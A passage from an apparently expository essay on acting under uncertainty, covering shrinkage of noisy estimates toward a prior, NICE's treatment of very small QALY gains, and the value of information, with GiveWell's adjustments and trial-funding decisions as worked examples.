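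Karnofsky also applied the formula to extravagant claims. Suppose our prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and an estimate of *X* has a typical error that is also *X*. The best guess is then *X*/(*X*² + 1), which is 0.5 when *X* is 1 but only 0.01 when *X* is 100. The philosopher Toby Ord, replying to the article, agreed that we should shrink estimates but thought bell curves were the wrong shape for such cases.

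Vaeth (2025) generalizes the result in *Imprecision Attenuates Updating*, proving that a less precise signal always leaves the best guess closer to the prior mean if the prior is symmetric and log-concave (which rules out very heavy tails) and the noise is symmetric with a single peak. Without symmetry and a single peak, the best guess can be further from the prior mean than the estimate. So Ord had a point about extreme claims, but ordinary rough estimates need shrinking under much weaker assumptions than Karnofsky's.

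Choosing the prior is harder, and two careful people who choose differently could shrink the same estimate by very different amounts. Another reader, David Barry, considered an estimate of $100 per life saved and assumed that it describes a charity in the top 5% of its kind. If the cost of saving a life varies by a factor of 10,000 across the middle 95% of such charities, a typical one saves a life for about $4,500. If the cost varies only by a factor of 10, a typical one saves a life for about $260.

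GiveWell mostly shrinks the inputs to its models rather than the final answer, because it finds it easier to judge what is plausible for each input. One trial found that treating children for parasitic worms raised their adult incomes by 10%, and GiveWell counts only 13% of that effect, partly because nobody has replicated it. Noah Haber, a critic of GiveWell's methods, proposed ranking programmes by a low estimate, such as the 20th percentile, to avoid favouring those whose estimates are too high by chance. GiveWell replied that this would penalise uncertainty a second time. It also admits that it can't tell whether its own adjustments bring it closer to the truth, since it never observes the true effects.

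### Small gains that might be real

Health economists routinely deal with very small differences. They measure benefits in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where a year in full health counts as one QALY and a year in a state valued at 0.7 counts as 0.7. Adding up QALYs across patients treats a year of full health as worth the same to everybody, which sets the exchange rate between people by assumption. Pollard, Latimer and colleagues (2026) studied gains below 0.01 QALYs, or less than four days of full health, in *Interpreting small differences in health utilities and incremental QALYS*. They did this work for NICE, which advises England's health service on which treatments to pay for.

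One might ignore gains that small if they fall below the minimal important difference, a threshold clinicians often use. It is the smallest change that patients regard as important and that would make a clinician consider changing their treatment. But Shaw, Longworth and colleagues (2024), in *A scoping review of the use of minimally important difference of EQ-5D*, found no agreed figure for the EQ-5D, a questionnaire that health economists often use to calculate QALYs. Of the 151 drug appraisals they examined, 58 discussed such a threshold, and 46 of those were German.

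Pollard and colleagues advise NICE not to apply any threshold to QALYs. They think any difference is relevant to the decision because health state values come from people's preferences. An average can also hide large effects, since a mean gain of 0.005 might be a gain of 0.05 for one patient in ten and nothing for the rest.

They also warn that the usual way of presenting results exaggerates the uncertainty. Suppose an app for anxiety costs £100 more per patient than ordinary care, and the health service will pay £20,000 for a QALY. The net benefit per patient is the QALYs gained multiplied by £20,000, minus the extra £100.

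| QALYs gained per patient | Cost per QALY | Net benefit per patient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | £16,700 | £20 |
| 0.004 | £25,000 | −£20 |
| 0.001 | £100,000 | −£80 |

The cost per QALY rises steeply as the gain approaches zero, but the net benefit changes by only £100 from the top row to the bottom. A committee that saw only the middle column might think it knew almost nothing about the app.

The argument from preferences shows that a small gain matters if it is real, but it doesn't show that a trial has found one. Pollard and colleagues therefore want committees to look at where the difference comes from and consider whether a randomised comparison of the two treatments deserves more confidence than an indirect one.

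If the committee must decide today, though, and the costs are equal, the option with the higher expected benefit is still the better choice, even if the difference isn't statistically significant. The health economist Karl Claxton argued for this position in *The irrelevance of inference* (1999). Requiring significance before acting would just favour whichever treatment is already in use. For the programmes with a measured ratio of 1.2, choosing the one with the higher estimate has a 60% chance of being right, compared with 50% for choosing at random.

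In some cases, though, more precision makes decisions worse. Horan, Manzini and Mariotti (2018), in *Precision May Harm*, describe a referee who scores two papers from 1 to 5. Paper A deserves a 5, but one time in ten the referee misjudges it as a 2. Paper B deserves a 3 and always gets it. A referee who reports every difference puts B ahead 10% of the time. A referee who can't distinguish neighbouring scores calls those cases a tie, and if the editor then tosses a coin, B wins only 5% of the time. B's narrow lead arises only when the referee has badly misjudged A, so ignoring it helps. Horan and colleagues find that finer distinctions generally help when errors are symmetric or have the same distribution for both options. A town would therefore need some evidence of lopsided errors before preferring a coin toss to a weak signal.

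### What new data are worth

The value of information is the expected gain from choosing after seeing new data instead of before. Suppose policy A is worth 3 of Ann's units and policy B is worth 2*k*, where *k* is the exchange rate between Ben's units and hers. If the town thinks *k* is equally likely to be 1 or 2, policy B is worth either 2 or 4, so the town expects 3 from either policy. If it could learn *k* first, it would choose A when *k* is 1 and B when *k* is 2, for an average of 3.5, so the information is worth 0.5 of Ann's units.

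A survey that identified the right rate three quarters of the time would be worth 0.25. Even a perfect measurement would be worth nothing if every plausible rate favoured the same policy, and it would be impossible if there were no exact rate to measure.

The value of new data depends on how far it could move the best guess, which may be much less than the total uncertainty. Suppose one policy leads by 2 units and the uncertainty about the lead follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. Learning the true difference would be worth about 3.1 units on average. But if nearly all the uncertainty comes from shared error, a larger survey with the same questionnaire might typically move the estimate by only 1 unit, and would then be worth less than 0.01 units. Measuring a known benefit more exactly is similarly unhelpful when conflicting reasons about distant effects leave a much wider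 range of expected values.

Brown, in *How does research affect philanthropy?*, shows how GiveWell calculates whether a trial is worth funding. A $2 million trial has a 30% chance of showing that a programme is 11 times as good as cash. If it does, GiveWell would move $10 million a year to that programme for ten years, from programmes that are 10 times as good as cash. With later benefits counted for somewhat less, the trial comes out at 12 times as good as cash, slightly better than the existing programmes. But the chance of a favourable result may itself be a rough guess, and if it were 20%, the figure would be about 8 and the trial would not be worth funding.

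Some of GiveWell's trials have changed its decisions. It spent $4 million on a trial of cash incentives for vaccination in Nigeria, which found an effect on full vaccination 1.7 times as large as GiveWell's previous best guess. GiveWell then gave the programme more than $100 million. It also put $250,000 towards a trial of a scheme that encouraged seasonal migration. The scheme's estimated cost-effectiveness roughly halved and fell below GiveWell's bar for funding, so GiveWell dropped plans to give it about $5 million a year. According to its *Podcast Episode 26* (2026), GiveWell made 18 grants in 2025, worth about $39 million, mainly to get information for later funding decisions.

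Other trials have been expensive and given decision-makers little useful information. *Methods for improving uncertainty analysis* cites work by Claxton and colleagues on streptokinase, a treatment for heart attacks. They found that the value of further information had become negligible well before researchers stopped running large trials. Health services could have adopted the treatment about five years earlier.

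Research can also change how an organization weighs benefits to different people against each other. In 2019 GiveWell counted preventing the death of a child under five as 47 times as valuable as doubling one person's consumption for a year. It then drew on a survey of the preferences of people like those its grants help, which put the figure at 143 by one method and 318 by another. GiveWell raised its own figure to 100.

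The survey's two methods give weights that differ by a factor of more than two, and GiveWell's weight of 100 is below both, so it is partly a judgment. Whether it is worth refining depends on the programmes under consideration. Suppose a programme's only benefit is preventing the deaths of young children, and GiveWell rates it at 5 times its benchmark with a weight of 100. With a weight of 143, the rating would rise to about 7, which would clear a bar of 6. A programme rated at 10 with the weight of 100 would clear the bar with either weight.
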